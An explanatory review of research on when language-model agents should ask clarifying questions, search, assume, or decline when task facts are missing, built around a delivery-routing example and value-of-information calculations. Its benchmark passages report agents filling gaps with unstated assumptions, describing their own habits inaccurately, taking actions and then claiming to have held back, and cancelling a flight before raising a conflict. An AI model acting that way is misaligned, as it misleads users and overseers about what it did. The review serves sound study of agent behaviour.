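# Should language-model agents ask clarifying questions when key facts are missing?

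## Planning when a key fact is missing

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works toward a goal over many steps. The model reads a request, chooses an action such as searching a database or running code, reads the result and chooses again, until it treats the job as done. Engineers call the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such agents as planning and acting with much less help from people. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Claude's maker Anthropic, notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It settles for an AI system with tools that let it take actions, which is close enough here.

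People who hand work to an agent often leave out something it needs. The agent can then ask a clarifying question, which requests the missing fact or preference, or proceed without asking. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispatcher who asks for the day's delivery routes without mentioning that one driver must be back by 10:00.

Suppose the agent in that case has two plans. The long route sends one driver on a single round that ends well after 10:00. It is worth 10 if the driver has no time limit and 0 if there is one, because then nobody can carry the plan out. The split route divides the stops between two drivers who both finish early. It uses more fuel and more hours, so it is worth only 7, with or without a limit. The better plan therefore depends on a fact the agent does not have. Whether the agent should ask depends on how likely a limit is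 and how disruptive it would be to interrupt the dispatcher.

### How the fact goes missing

Tang and colleagues built Ask2Decide, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of 43 planning problems in routing, scheduling, staffing and similar work. They sorted the hidden facts by why the records lack them. Some facts were never written down because the staff already know them, such as that the vans hold at most 60 crates. Others became true after the records were last updated, as when a truck breaks down in the morning, a hotel chain places a new order, or a grid company changes its rules. Sometimes the record is wrong, as when a worker's certificate for nursing checks has lapsed but the file still lists that worker for them. The driver's 10:00 limit could be missing for any of these reasons.

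Users also leave out preferences, usually because they never thought to state them. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) introduces shopping tasks in which the whole request is something like "Find me milks & creams". The agent learns the shopper's dietary needs, package size and price cap only if it asks about them.

A missing fact often leaves no visible blank. In one Ask2Decide task, the records give the vehicle's return time as 11:40, but the true time is 10:00. Across the benchmark, 48% of the hidden facts change a number in the planning problem, so the agent starts from an old value instead of an empty field, and its plan fails even though its file looks complete.

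Incomplete requests are also common outside the laboratory. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 recorded exchanges between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. The sample is small and covers only one kind of work. Anthropic examined 500,000 completed turns in its coding agent, Claude Code, and classified the reasons the agent had stopped on its own. About 13% of these stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and another 12% were to get missing credentials or access. These percentages are rough because Claude did the classifying.

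### Underspecified tasks and ambiguous requests

An ambiguous request has more than one reasonable reading. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it emerges that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. The agent could finish the report under either reading. The description of an underspecified task, by contrast, lacks a fact needed to determine a correct result, so reading it more carefully doesn't help.

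*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification by splitting problem-solving into two stages. The solver first translates the words into variables, constraints that link them, and a target variable, then solves for the target. Ambiguity arises in the first stage, when the same words fit several different problems, while underspecification arises in the second, when the problem is clear but the known values do not determine the target. In the paper's smallest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the solver must find how many she has now. This translates to *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, with *x*₁ = 1. Nobody is likely to misread the question, but *y* can't be determined without *x*₀, the number of eggs she started with. Li and colleagues call a set of variables sufficient if knowing their values determines the target, and here *x*₀ alone is sufficient.

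The delivery task is underspecified because it leaves out the driver's limit. If the dispatcher had asked for "the shortest routes", the request would also have been ambiguous, because "shortest" could refer to distance or time. A single question can resolve either problem, so researchers do not always distinguish between them.

Definitions of underspecification also vary in strictness. Li and colleagues require that the target be impossible to derive. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as underspecified if the missing information would stop an expert from producing a successful solution. The delivery agent's problem is milder than either definition suggests, because the split route works whatever the answer is, although the agent cannot determine which plan is best.

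### Who has the answer

An agent may still be able to find a fact that the request leaves out. Zhang and colleagues distinguish information already in the conversation, information the agent can retrieve with its tools, and information only the user has. Asking for the drivers' hours wastes the dispatcher's time if the agent can open a spreadsheet that lists them. But the agent can't look up a dentist's appointment that the driver mentioned to the dispatcher over coffee.

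Software work raises many questions about how a program should behave and about which files need changing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues separate the two and treat questions about file locations as redundant, since an agent can find the files from the code. In other settings, the agent has no one to ask. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, put agents in a set of rooms without telling them how the rooms connected. The agents could learn the layout only by trying to move.

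Sometimes the user doesn't have the fact either. Liu and colleagues describe a user whose shop checkout keeps timing out and who asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments had in fact gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, so asking them would get a wrong answer or none, but the agent could find the answer in the logs. Liu and colleagues judged that the agent could have used the project itself to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in the 100 recorded exchanges.

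When the answer does have to come from someone, experimenters must decide who or what supplies it. The cleanest choice is an oracle, an answer source that replies truthfully to any question within its scope. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one for the logic, mathematics and gene-regulation problems in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*. The agent names a variable, and a short algorithm returns its value. They avoid free conversation because it makes failures harder to interpret, since an agent might fail after asking a bad question or after getting an unhelpful reply to a good one.

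Most studies of practical tasks use a simulated user, a second language model that has the missing facts and answers the agent's questions. The instructions for this model matter a good deal. In the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, it answers only from the original bug report and otherwise replies that it doesn't have the information. In *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), it answers questions about the deleted details and responds to any other question by advising the agent to use its best judgment.

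Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, a role normally given to a language model, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative and tended to give complete information at the start, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7.

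Tang and colleagues found that when an agent proposed a wrong plan, people rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the correcting fact in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. But simulated users did not always make the agent look better. On the 22 tasks where Tang and colleagues could compare the two, the agent's first plan was unworkable in 48.5% of runs with the simulated user and 32.9% with people. After revisions, the rates were 6.1% with the simulated user and 7.6% with people, a small difference in the opposite direction. The people in both studies were also playing a part. They had read the missing facts on a screen minutes before, whereas a real dispatcher might have known the driver for years.

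### Removing a fact on purpose

To find out what asking achieves, researchers usually remove a fact from a task that agents can already solve and see what happens. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did this with 500 bug reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software problems that human reviewers had judged to be adequately described. They had a language model rewrite each report with much of the detail removed, then tested agents under three conditions. In the first, agents saw only the less detailed report and could not ask questions. In the second, they saw the same report but could question a simulated user who had the original. In the third, the full-information condition, they got the original report at the start.

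Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks with full information, 40 with key facts removed, and 60 when it can ask about them. Removing the facts makes it fail 40 more tasks, and asking lets it solve 20 of those. It fails the other 20 because it never asked the necessary questions or failed to use the answers. Without the full-information run, evaluators can't tell poor asking from poor programming. The run without questions is just as necessary, because agents guess well more often than one might expect. Huang, Zhang and colleagues note that in MediQ, an earlier test of medical question-asking, one mid-sized model picked the right answer in roughly 60 to 70% of cases from the incomplete description alone.

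For the same reason, deleting a sentence does not necessarily make a task underspecified. Pu and colleagues first keep only tasks on which agents show some competence when nothing is missing, then delete one or two details (about the goal, a constraint, an input or the context) and run agents on what is left. They count the gap as critical to the outcome if every attempt fails, and as benign if the agents reliably fill in the detail. This seems a better test than asking a person or a model whether a request looks incomplete.

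In the main comparison by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the prompt required agents to ask questions, because most models would otherwise ask none. The result therefore measures how much answers help an agent, but gives little evidence about whether it would have asked for them. The simulated user could also reveal which files needed changing, which the original reports did not always contain, so the full-information condition is not a strict upper limit on performance. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, have no run without questions. They use an optimization program to check that plans built on the records alone are no longer the best ones under the true facts. They also score the agent's first plan separately from its last, because a rejected plan is a clue that something is missing.

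Many of these studies report success as pass@3, the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. The measure comes from Chen and colleagues' 2021 work on code generation. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that the general version, pass@*k*, estimates the probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen attempts is correct, and assumes that the attempts are independent. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, its expected pass@3 is 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

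That formula favors agents that guess. If the driver does have to be back by 10:00 and the agent chooses between the long route and the split route by coin toss, its expected pass@3 is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, even though half its plans are useless. The dispatcher gets only one plan, and a modest gain in pass@3 from asking may hide a larger gain in the reliability of any single attempt.

A question budget is a limit on how many questions an agent may ask in one task. Zhang and colleagues count every optional request for the user's input after the opening message, whether it seeks a fact, a confirmation or a reaction to a suggestion. They don't count exchanges that the task's rules require, such as proving one's identity. Once the agent has used up its budget, the system refuses further questions and the agent must continue without them. Tang and colleagues instead cap replies at 15 messages per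 task, and their simulated user asks for a narrower question if one message covers more than three objects. Without such a rule, an agent could ask "any other constraints?" and collect everything at once. Budgets of three questions in two different studies are therefore comparable only if both studies also limit what a single question may contain.

### The dispute

Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue for asking because an agent that fills a gap with an unwarranted assumption can present a wrong result with confidence, misuse powerful tools and waste computing time on work that someone must redo. Pu and colleagues point out that each question interrupts a person and delays the work until the reply arrives, and that too many questions reduce the user's trust in the agent. Zhang and colleagues add that some questions are unnecessary because the user has already answered them or the agent could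 have looked up the answer. The delivery agent will eventually send a driver on a route that cannot be finished by 10:00 if it never asks, but asking about every driver, van and parcel would leave the dispatcher with much of the planning still to do.

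## What an agent can do instead of asking

If the delivery agent doesn't ask the dispatcher about the drivers' hours, it still has to decide how to handle them. It can assume that no driver has a time limit, with or without saying so. It can also search for the answer, choose the split route because it works whether or not there is a limit, write a plan that covers both cases, or decline to produce any routes. These options differ in their drawbacks and in who bears the consequences when they go wrong.

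### Assuming, silently or openly

The quickest option is to assume that no driver has a limit and hand over the long route. This needs only a plausible default and takes up nobody's time. If the chance of a limit is *p*, the long route is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average, while the split route is always worth 7, so the assumption is better only when *p* is below 30%. Pryor and Collins similarly argue in *Planning for Contingencies*, a 1996 paper on automated planning, that relying on an assumption can be worthwhile if there is little uncertainty or if recovering from a mistake is easy. They contrast this with someone who leaves an umbrella at home because the forecast is sunny, and so can't use it once it rains.

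The dispatcher also can't correct an assumption that the agent doesn't disclose. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah, how much or why. An agent that fills in those details makes a decision that belongs to the user.

An agent planning van routes can state its assumption in one line: "These routes assume that every driver is free until noon." The dispatcher can then object if they read the line before the vans leave. But the agent has to notice that it is making an assumption, and it won't if it is relying on an outdated return time in the records.

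Models differ considerably in whether they state their assumptions. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each with a simulated user. A judge model then classified each run, with five labels for how the agent handled missing information: it asked and waited, asked while going ahead, went ahead on stated assumptions, went ahead on unstated ones, or left the point out. Most GPT and Claude models, except the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen's and Google's models often filled the gap without asking or saying so. Song and colleagues note that a traveler who relies on public transport might then book a room before discovering that the agent's itinerary requires a car.

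A model's description of how it handles missing information is a poor guide to what it does. When Song and colleagues gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about their usual approach, the models chose "proceeds with flagged assumptions" 62.1% of the time, but they did this 35.5% of the time in the recorded tasks. Instructions also had little effect. Song and colleagues told two Gemma models to handle missing information in whichever way they used least. The larger model's use of that approach rose from 1.6% to 11.6% and the smaller model's stayed at 1.6%, although both complied more than 96% of the time when told to use decorative symbols.

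*AgentHabit* describes what agents do but does not score which habit serves users best. Its judge model is also imperfect, and agreed with the majority of three human annotators in about 84% of the cases used to select it. The rates are accurate enough to show that agents often make unstated assumptions, but they don't measure how many of those assumptions were wrong.

### Searching for the fact

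The agent could instead look through the drivers' calendars, the shift records or last week's routes. Searching takes time and computing power but none of the dispatcher's attention. It works if the fact is written down somewhere the agent can reach.

In customer service, an agent can usually look up the missing information. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline tasks, by whether the missing information concerned the user or the outside world. In 89.1% of cases it concerned the outside world, such as the state of a booking or the airline's rules, and in 10.9% it concerned the user. They describe a traveler who wants to move to a "later" flight. An agent that only asks questions learns what the traveler means by "later" but also asks for a ticket number it could have looked up,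 while an agent that only searches finds the available flights but books the wrong one.

Li and colleagues built a system that chooses between the two sources. It samples several readings of what the user wants and estimates, for each reading, how likely the agent is to take each possible next action. It then splits the total uncertainty about the next action into two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement between readings + average uncertainty within a reading

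The system measures uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and one bit when two actions are equally likely. Suppose a traveler's request has two readings, and each points with certainty to a different flight. The total is one bit, all of it from disagreement between the readings, so the agent should ask the traveler. Now suppose the same two flights are equally likely under both readings. The total is again one bit, but knowing what the traveler meant would not reduce it, so the agent should check the booking system. The system asks the user when disagreement exceeds a set threshold, looks for information elsewhere when only the remaining uncertainty does, and otherwise acts. Questions come first because the agent may not know what to look up until it knows what the user wants.

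On τ-bench the system completed 28.17% of tasks on average, 4.57 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and took 2.17 fewer steps. The comparison used the same tasks for all methods and included some built around questions and others around checking. The low success rate partly reflects the small model that Li and colleagues used as the agent, and stronger agents may gain more or less from the same rule.

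Searching does worst when the records support several answers and only the user knows which one they meant. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-step web research questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 planted ambiguities. One question refers to a city that ranks among the top three for beer festivals. The city is Munich if the user means the top three in the world, or Harbin if they mean the top three in China. Both cities fit the other clues, so further searching only finds more evidence for each.

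Tao and colleagues compared nine models at 146 ambiguous points that all nine had reached. Models that guessed after at most three searches got past the point 56.5% of the time. Models that searched more than three times before guessing did slightly worse, at 51.9%, and this was true of eight of the nine. Models that searched and then asked the simulated user got past it 93.4% of the time.

Tao and colleagues suggest that a model that keeps searching has often already found several candidates and is unsure which is right, but doesn't ask. This is plausible, but the models decided how long to search, and they probably searched longer on harder questions. That alone could explain a gap of less than five points, though it is much less likely to explain the gap of roughly 40 points between guessing and asking. Some of the larger gap comes from the benchmark's design, because Tao and colleagues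 removed a distinguishing detail from each question and gave it to the simulated user, who would supply it if the model asked a well-aimed question.

The results provide almost no evidence about asking before any search, because each model did this at most seven times. Models often missed the better option, which was to search and then ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this at 54.8% of the points, the highest rate of the nine models. Hunyuan 3.0 Preview did so at 22.6%, and at 52.7% it searched at length and then guessed.

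### Exploring, or planning on a guess

When no record exists, an agent may be able to learn the fact by acting. The delivery agent could send the driver out on the long route and learn about the appointment at 9:40, when the driver turns back. Exploration is often much less wasteful than this.

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues reported a direct comparison of exploring and assuming. In Coin Collector, the first of their two test environments, the agent knows which of nine unmapped rooms holds a coin and must find a way there. A conservative agent plans only over connections it has seen, moves into an unexplored room, looks around and plans again. An aggressive agent makes up the missing connections, writes a complete route to the coin, and replans when it tries to go through a door that isn't there. Neither agent had a person to ask, so the study provides no evidence about asking itself.

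Some of the aggressive agents also received statistics about the layouts, for example, that one room was directly east of another 86% of the time. The table shows averages over three models, with 100 problems per model, for agents that wrote their own plans.

| How the agent planned | Solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen connections only | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
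| Assumed connections, no statistics | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Assumed connections, with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Assumed at first, then seen connections only, with statistics | 100% | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Nearly every agent reached the coin. Without statistics, assuming saved few model calls and led to many more failed attempts. With statistics, assuming took about 40% fewer model calls than the conservative approach, though it still failed more often. The agents in the last row started by assuming and became conservative after a certain number of failures, so they made fewer mistakes but lost some of the savings.

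Huang and colleagues found much the same in ALFWorld, where an agent has to find a household object and move it to another room. They provided no statistics there, but a model can use common sense to guess which room is likely to hold a given object. The two models run on all 100 problems needed about a third fewer calls when they made assumptions, but again had more failed attempts. The results were less consistent for agents that translated the problem into a formal language and left the planning to a conventional program. In ALFWorld their success rates were far lower, and the conservative versions failed more often than the aggressive ones.

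The 40% figure probably overstates the benefit of making assumptions. Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the same problems they used for testing, so the statistics were exactly right, which a company's records seldom are. They also withheld the statistics from the conservative agents, so the saving combines the benefit of having the statistics with the benefit of making assumptions based on them. An agent that used the statistics only to decide which door to try first might have kept much of the saving with fewer failures, but they did not test one.

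The formal-language agents also treated likely connections almost as facts. One model sometimes put back a connection it had already seen was absent. A delivery agent with the same habit might read that 86% of drivers have no time limit and plan as though no driver had one. The long route would still be the better bet, at 8.6 against 7, but it would fail on about one day in seven, and the agent would have no plan for that.

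### Plans that cope with either answer

The split route works whether or not there is a limit. To choose it, the agent must think of the possible limit and check that the plan would still work under it. The agent loses 3 points on every day when there was no limit. If the depot has only one driver, there may be no such plan. A plan that is safe against one unknown may also fail because of another, such as a van that holds fewer crates than the agent supposed. *AgentHabit* has no separate label for this choice, so its results don't show how often agents make it.

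A contingent plan has branches, and whoever carries it out picks one when the missing fact becomes known. The driver might start with the stops that both plans share and call in at 9:00, then carry on unless there is a limit, in which case a second driver takes over the remaining stops. This could save much of the cost of the split route, but the second driver has to be on standby, and the limit has to be discovered before the first driver is too far out to get back. Here, it is discovered because the dispatcher's office asks the driver. A branch often postpones a question or passes it to someone else without removing the need to ask it.

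Researchers worked out how to build such plans long before language models existed. Classical planning programs assumed complete knowledge of the starting conditions and the effects of every action, so their plans didn't need branches. Pryor and Collins wrote a planner called Cassandra that dropped these assumptions. Its plans contain decision steps, where whoever is executing the plan picks a branch. Making that choice requires knowledge, and Cassandra treats getting that knowledge as a goal like any other, so it adds steps to obtain it and makes sure they don't interfere with the rest of the plan. It also labels each step with the circumstances in which it is needed.

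Pryor and Collins acknowledged that Cassandra needed a complete list of the things that could vary and of every value they could take. It could not use probabilities or judge whether a possibility was worth preparing for, and it was too slow for practical use. The number of cases also grows quickly, since ten independent yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations. A language model can write a branch such as "if the driver has to be back early" in a second, but it can't write one for a possibility it hasn't identified.

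The version of Cassandra that Pryor and Collins describe could not find plans like the split route, because it could only find plans that choose between courses of action. For example, it could not solve a puzzle from planning research in which one of two packages contains a bomb and dunking a package in the toilet makes it safe. The solution is to dunk both packages without learning which one held the bomb.

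Cassandra plans how to get the knowledge it needs, which leads fairly directly to planners that ask for it. In *LLM+Reasoning+Planning for Supporting Incomplete User Queries in Presence of APIs*, Agarwal, Sreepathy and colleagues (2024) used a language model to translate requests about business accounts into a formal problem, which they passed to a classical planner. Such a planner is given what must be true before each action and what will be true after it. Producing a profit and loss report, for example, requires a start date and an end date. Agarwal and colleagues added an action named get_info_api, which the planner can use to get any missing value from the user or another system. If a user types only "Profit and loss report", the resulting plan is to get the start date, get the end date and then run the report.

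The system produced the right plan for about 112 of 116 incomplete requests with a single goal when it used GPT-4 for the translation. GPT-4 alone got about 4 right and tended to invent the missing values. It also asked unnecessary questions when the request was complete. On 36 incomplete requests with several goals, the system's success rate ranged from 75% to 100%, depending on the request type, and GPT-4 alone got none right.

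This comparison of asking and guessing on the same requests is rather favorable to asking. Agarwal and colleagues scored the plan, so nobody had to answer any questions. They had also listed by hand the inputs each action requires, so a missing date was obvious. The planner had no action for guessing, so it never compared asking a question with making an assumption. It would have asked about the driver's time limit only if someone had already listed the return time as a required input.

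### Declining to act

An agent can also refuse to plan the routes. This prevents a bad plan, but the parcels stay in the depot, so refusing is no safer than doing nothing. *Designing for Doubt* recommends that the agent name the missing details, ask only for those the next step needs, and restate what it will do once it has them, which effectively makes the refusal a clarifying question.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents recognize when to hold back. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, built by an automated pipeline and set in simulated software environments. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair. The second differs by a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, a contradictory instruction or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the first task and holds back on the second, so an agent that always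 acts or always refuses scores zero.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 17 models, passing 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Models were correct on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. They were better at recognizing a missing tool than a gap in the request. They passed 67% of the missing-tool pairs, but only about 51% of those with a missing detail and 39% of those where the request could mean more than one action.

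In *AgentAbstain*, the agent went ahead in 19.7% of the runs where it should have held back. In another 17.8%, it avoided the harmful action but never clearly refused or asked, which leaves the user unsure whether anything has happened. In 2.6%, it took the action and then told the user that it had held back. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, by which point refusing could no longer help. Models were no more cautious when the task would change something, holding back correctly in 58.5% of those cases, compared with 61.8% when the task was only to produce a report.

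Liu and colleagues count clarifying questions and refusals as equally correct ways to hold back. That is reasonable for a test of restraint, but *AgentAbstain* therefore can't show which leaves the user better off, or how often models chose each.

### A draft with a question attached

An agent can combine these options. It can send the dispatcher a set of routes, state its assumptions, and end by asking, "Does anyone need to be back before noon?" *AgentHabit* has a label for going ahead and also asking, but Song and colleagues did not score results, so it offers no evidence on whether this works better than asking first.

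Giving the dispatcher a draft plan along with an explicit question would probably help. The dispatcher gets a usable plan straight away and can ignore the question if the plan is fine. The draft may also jog their memory, since it is easier to look at a timetable and spot a driver who won't be back in time than to recall every appointment from nothing. The explicit question matters because Tang and colleagues found that people often reject a bad plan without saying what is wrong with it.

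The main risk is that the reply comes late or not at all and the draft is carried out as written, so it matters which plan the agent sends. If it sends the long route and hears nothing, the plan is worth 0 on a day with a limit. If it sends the split route and offers to switch to the long one if everyone is free, the plan loses at most 3 points without a reply. The agent also has to wait for a reply before doing anything it can't undo, such as sending out the vans.

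### Which option suits which gap

DiscoBench and the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues are the only studies here that scored both asking and an alternative on the same tasks. None of them tested robust or branching plans, so the conditions for using those options are based more on reasoning than on measurement.

It makes sense to search first when the fact is probably on record, as most facts in customer service are. Searching stops making sense once the agent has found two answers that fit equally well and the choice between them depends on what the user meant. Exploration suits cases where a wrong step would do little harm and the agent can reverse it.

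An agent can reasonably assume a missing fact when one answer is much more likely than the others and a mistake would be easy to fix. Huang and colleagues recommend making assumptions under roughly these conditions, and prefer planning on observed facts when reliable background knowledge is lacking or failure would have serious consequences. The agent should normally state what it assumed, since that takes only a line of text. It can reasonably leave out assumptions about details the user would not want to hear about, such as the order of two stops on the same street.

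A plan that works either way is a good option when it is only slightly worse than the best plan and the agent can list what might go wrong. If the safe plan is much worse than the best one, it is better to prepare a separate plan for each possible answer, provided the unknowns are few and the answer will arrive before the plans diverge. Declining makes sense when the action is irreversible, no safe alternative exists, and waiting does little harm. If the work is easy to revise and the user is likely to read it in time, the agent can send a draft with a question.

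The delivery agent could sensibly check the drivers' calendars first, then send the split route with its assumptions and a question.

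## When a question is worth its cost

If the calendars don't show whether a driver has to be back early, the delivery agent must decide whether to interrupt the dispatcher. Under decision theory, it should compare the best plan it could choose now with the best plan it could choose after hearing the answer. The expected improvement is called the value of information, and the agent should ask if that value exceeds the burden of asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and to Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*.

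### The rule and a worked example

For a question *q*, the value of information is

VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y* | *q*) · V(*y*) − V₀

and the agent should ask if VoI(*q*) > *c*(*q*).

Here *y* is a possible answer, P(*y* | *q*) is the probability that asking *q* brings that answer, and the sum runs over all the answers. V₀ is the expected value of the best plan before asking. The agent finds it by averaging the worth of each plan *a*, U(*a*, θ), over the possible facts θ, weighted by probability, and taking the highest average. V(*y*) is the same quantity after the answer *y* has changed the probabilities. The cost of asking, *c*(*q*), must be in the same units as U.

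In the delivery case, θ is whether the driver has to be back by 10:00. If the chance of this limit is 20%, the long route (worth 10 without the limit and 0 with it) has an expected value of 8, compared with 7 for the split route, so an agent that doesn't ask does better with the long route. An agent that asks can choose the long route on the 80% of days without a limit and the split route on the rest, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4. The question is worth the difference of 1.4, which comes entirely from the days with a limit, when the answer changes the agent's choice and raises the value from 0 to 7.

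| Chance of a limit | Best plan now | Worth now | Worth after an answer | Value of the question | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Long route | 9.8 | 9.94 | 0.14 | 0.14 bits |
| 20% | Long route | 8 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 0.72 bits |
| 30% | Either | 7 | 9.1 | 2.1 | 0.88 bits |
| 50% | Split route | 7 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 1 bit |
| 80% | Split route | 7 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 bits |

The value of asking peaks when the chance of a limit is 30%, where the two plans have the same expected payoff. If an interruption carries a penalty of 0.5, asking is worthwhile when that chance is between about 7% and 83%. Outside that range, the agent is sure enough to proceed without asking.

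These figures assume that the dispatcher always gives a useful reply. If half the questions don't get one, the 1.4 falls to 0.7, while the burden of asking stays the same.

Ignoring the cost of asking, an answer can't make the expected result worse, because the agent can always keep its original plan. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an agent that updates its probabilities correctly and picks the best plan from the same list before and after the answer. Asking gains nothing if no answer would change the plan, as when an agent would send the long route whatever the dispatcher said.

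*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) uses the first half of the formula to rank questions on technical help forums. In its example, someone wants help configuring environment variables on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Asking which release they have is sensible because the answer will probably help. Asking about the make of their wifi card is unlikely to help, and asking whether they run one exact build is too narrow, since "no" leaves almost everything open. Each question's score is the usefulness of the post once an answer is added, averaged over the likely answers. The score leaves out V₀, which is the same for every question and so doesn't affect the ranking. It also leaves out the cost of asking, so it can pick the best question but can't show whether to ask it.

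Rao and Daumé trained their model on about 77,000 posts and had pairs of experts judge ten candidate questions for each of 500 posts. The model's first choice was a question that at least one expert had marked as best for 27.7% of the posts, compared with 25.2% for a similar neural network without the expected-value structure and 17.5% for random choice. The lead over the similar network is small, and the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant when the question originally asked on the forum was excluded from the candidates.

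### Why reducing uncertainty is a different goal

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty. This can rank questions differently from their value, because a fact can be uncertain without affecting the decision. Suppose the driver is equally likely to take either of two identical vans. Asking which van the driver will take has an information gain of one bit, more than asking about a limit that has a 20% chance of applying. But the question about the van is worth nothing, because neither answer would change the route.

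Even for a single fact, the two measures can give different results about when to ask. Information gain is 0.72 bits whether the chance of a limit is 20% or 80%, but the question is worth 1.4 at 20% and 0.6 at 80%. At 80%, the agent would send the split route anyway, so an answer can at most improve a 7 to a 10.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that, under the same formula, the value of a question equals its information gain when the reward is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to the truth and questions cost nothing. That reward suits an agent whose only job is to find out what is true, but the dispatcher wants a good set of routes.

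### Estimating the value with a language model

The delivery example specifies two possible facts, two plans, and what each plan is worth. An ordinary request doesn't give an agent this information, so three recent systems use a language model to fill in the missing quantities.

In Dong and colleagues' method, the model assigns a probability to each item on a list of possibilities, such as 15 diseases a patient might have. It then proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, usually yes or no. For each question, the model predicts how a patient with each disease would reply, which yields the probability of each answer. It then adds each possible answer to the conversation and estimates the disease probabilities again. A program finds the value of the best action under these new probabilities and averages it over the answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. From that average,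 it subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value.

The main test is a version of Twenty Questions with two levels of stakes. Picking the right animal from a list of 100 earns 1 point, and picking the right disease earns 10. The combined score covers ten animal games for each diagnosis, so a perfect player who needed no questions would score 20. With 0.01 points deducted per question, the agent scored 14.14 using GPT-4.1. The best version of a common alternative, which keeps asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold, scored 11.49. However, a fixed schedule of 20 questions per animal and 10 per patient scored slightly higher than both, at 14.40.

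The fixed schedule's score fell to 6.00 when the cost per question rose to 0.05. The best fixed schedule at that cost, with 10 questions per animal, scored 8.30, and the value-of-information agent scored 9.07. But that agent hardly reacted to the higher cost, asking 11.5 questions per animal instead of 11.8, so its lead came mainly from asking a moderate number of questions that happened to suit both costs. The agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash did adapt, asking roughly half as many questions about animals.

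Dong and colleagues also ran the Gemini agent at five costs. At each cost, they compared it with the best alternative they found after trying many settings.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value-of-information agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

At a cost of 0.20, the best alternative was to ask nothing. An agent with accurate estimates should do at least as well on average, because it can always choose not to ask. The negative score suggests that the Gemini agent overestimated the value of the answers. Similarly, on a shopping task at a cost of 0.05, the GPT-4.1 agent scored 0.52, compared with 0.54 for buying something without asking. So the method worked best when the cost of asking was fairly low, and was least reliable when the best choice was not to ask.

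One pair of games shows the advantage of weighing the stakes as well as confidence. In a diagnosis game worth 10 points, an agent following the confidence rule would have stopped after nine questions, with 90% confidence in the wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent kept asking because of the points at stake, and after 13 questions it had changed its diagnosis to constipation. When guessing an animal for 1 point, it stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence. Under the confidence rule, it would have asked nine more to confirm that the animal was an alpaca.

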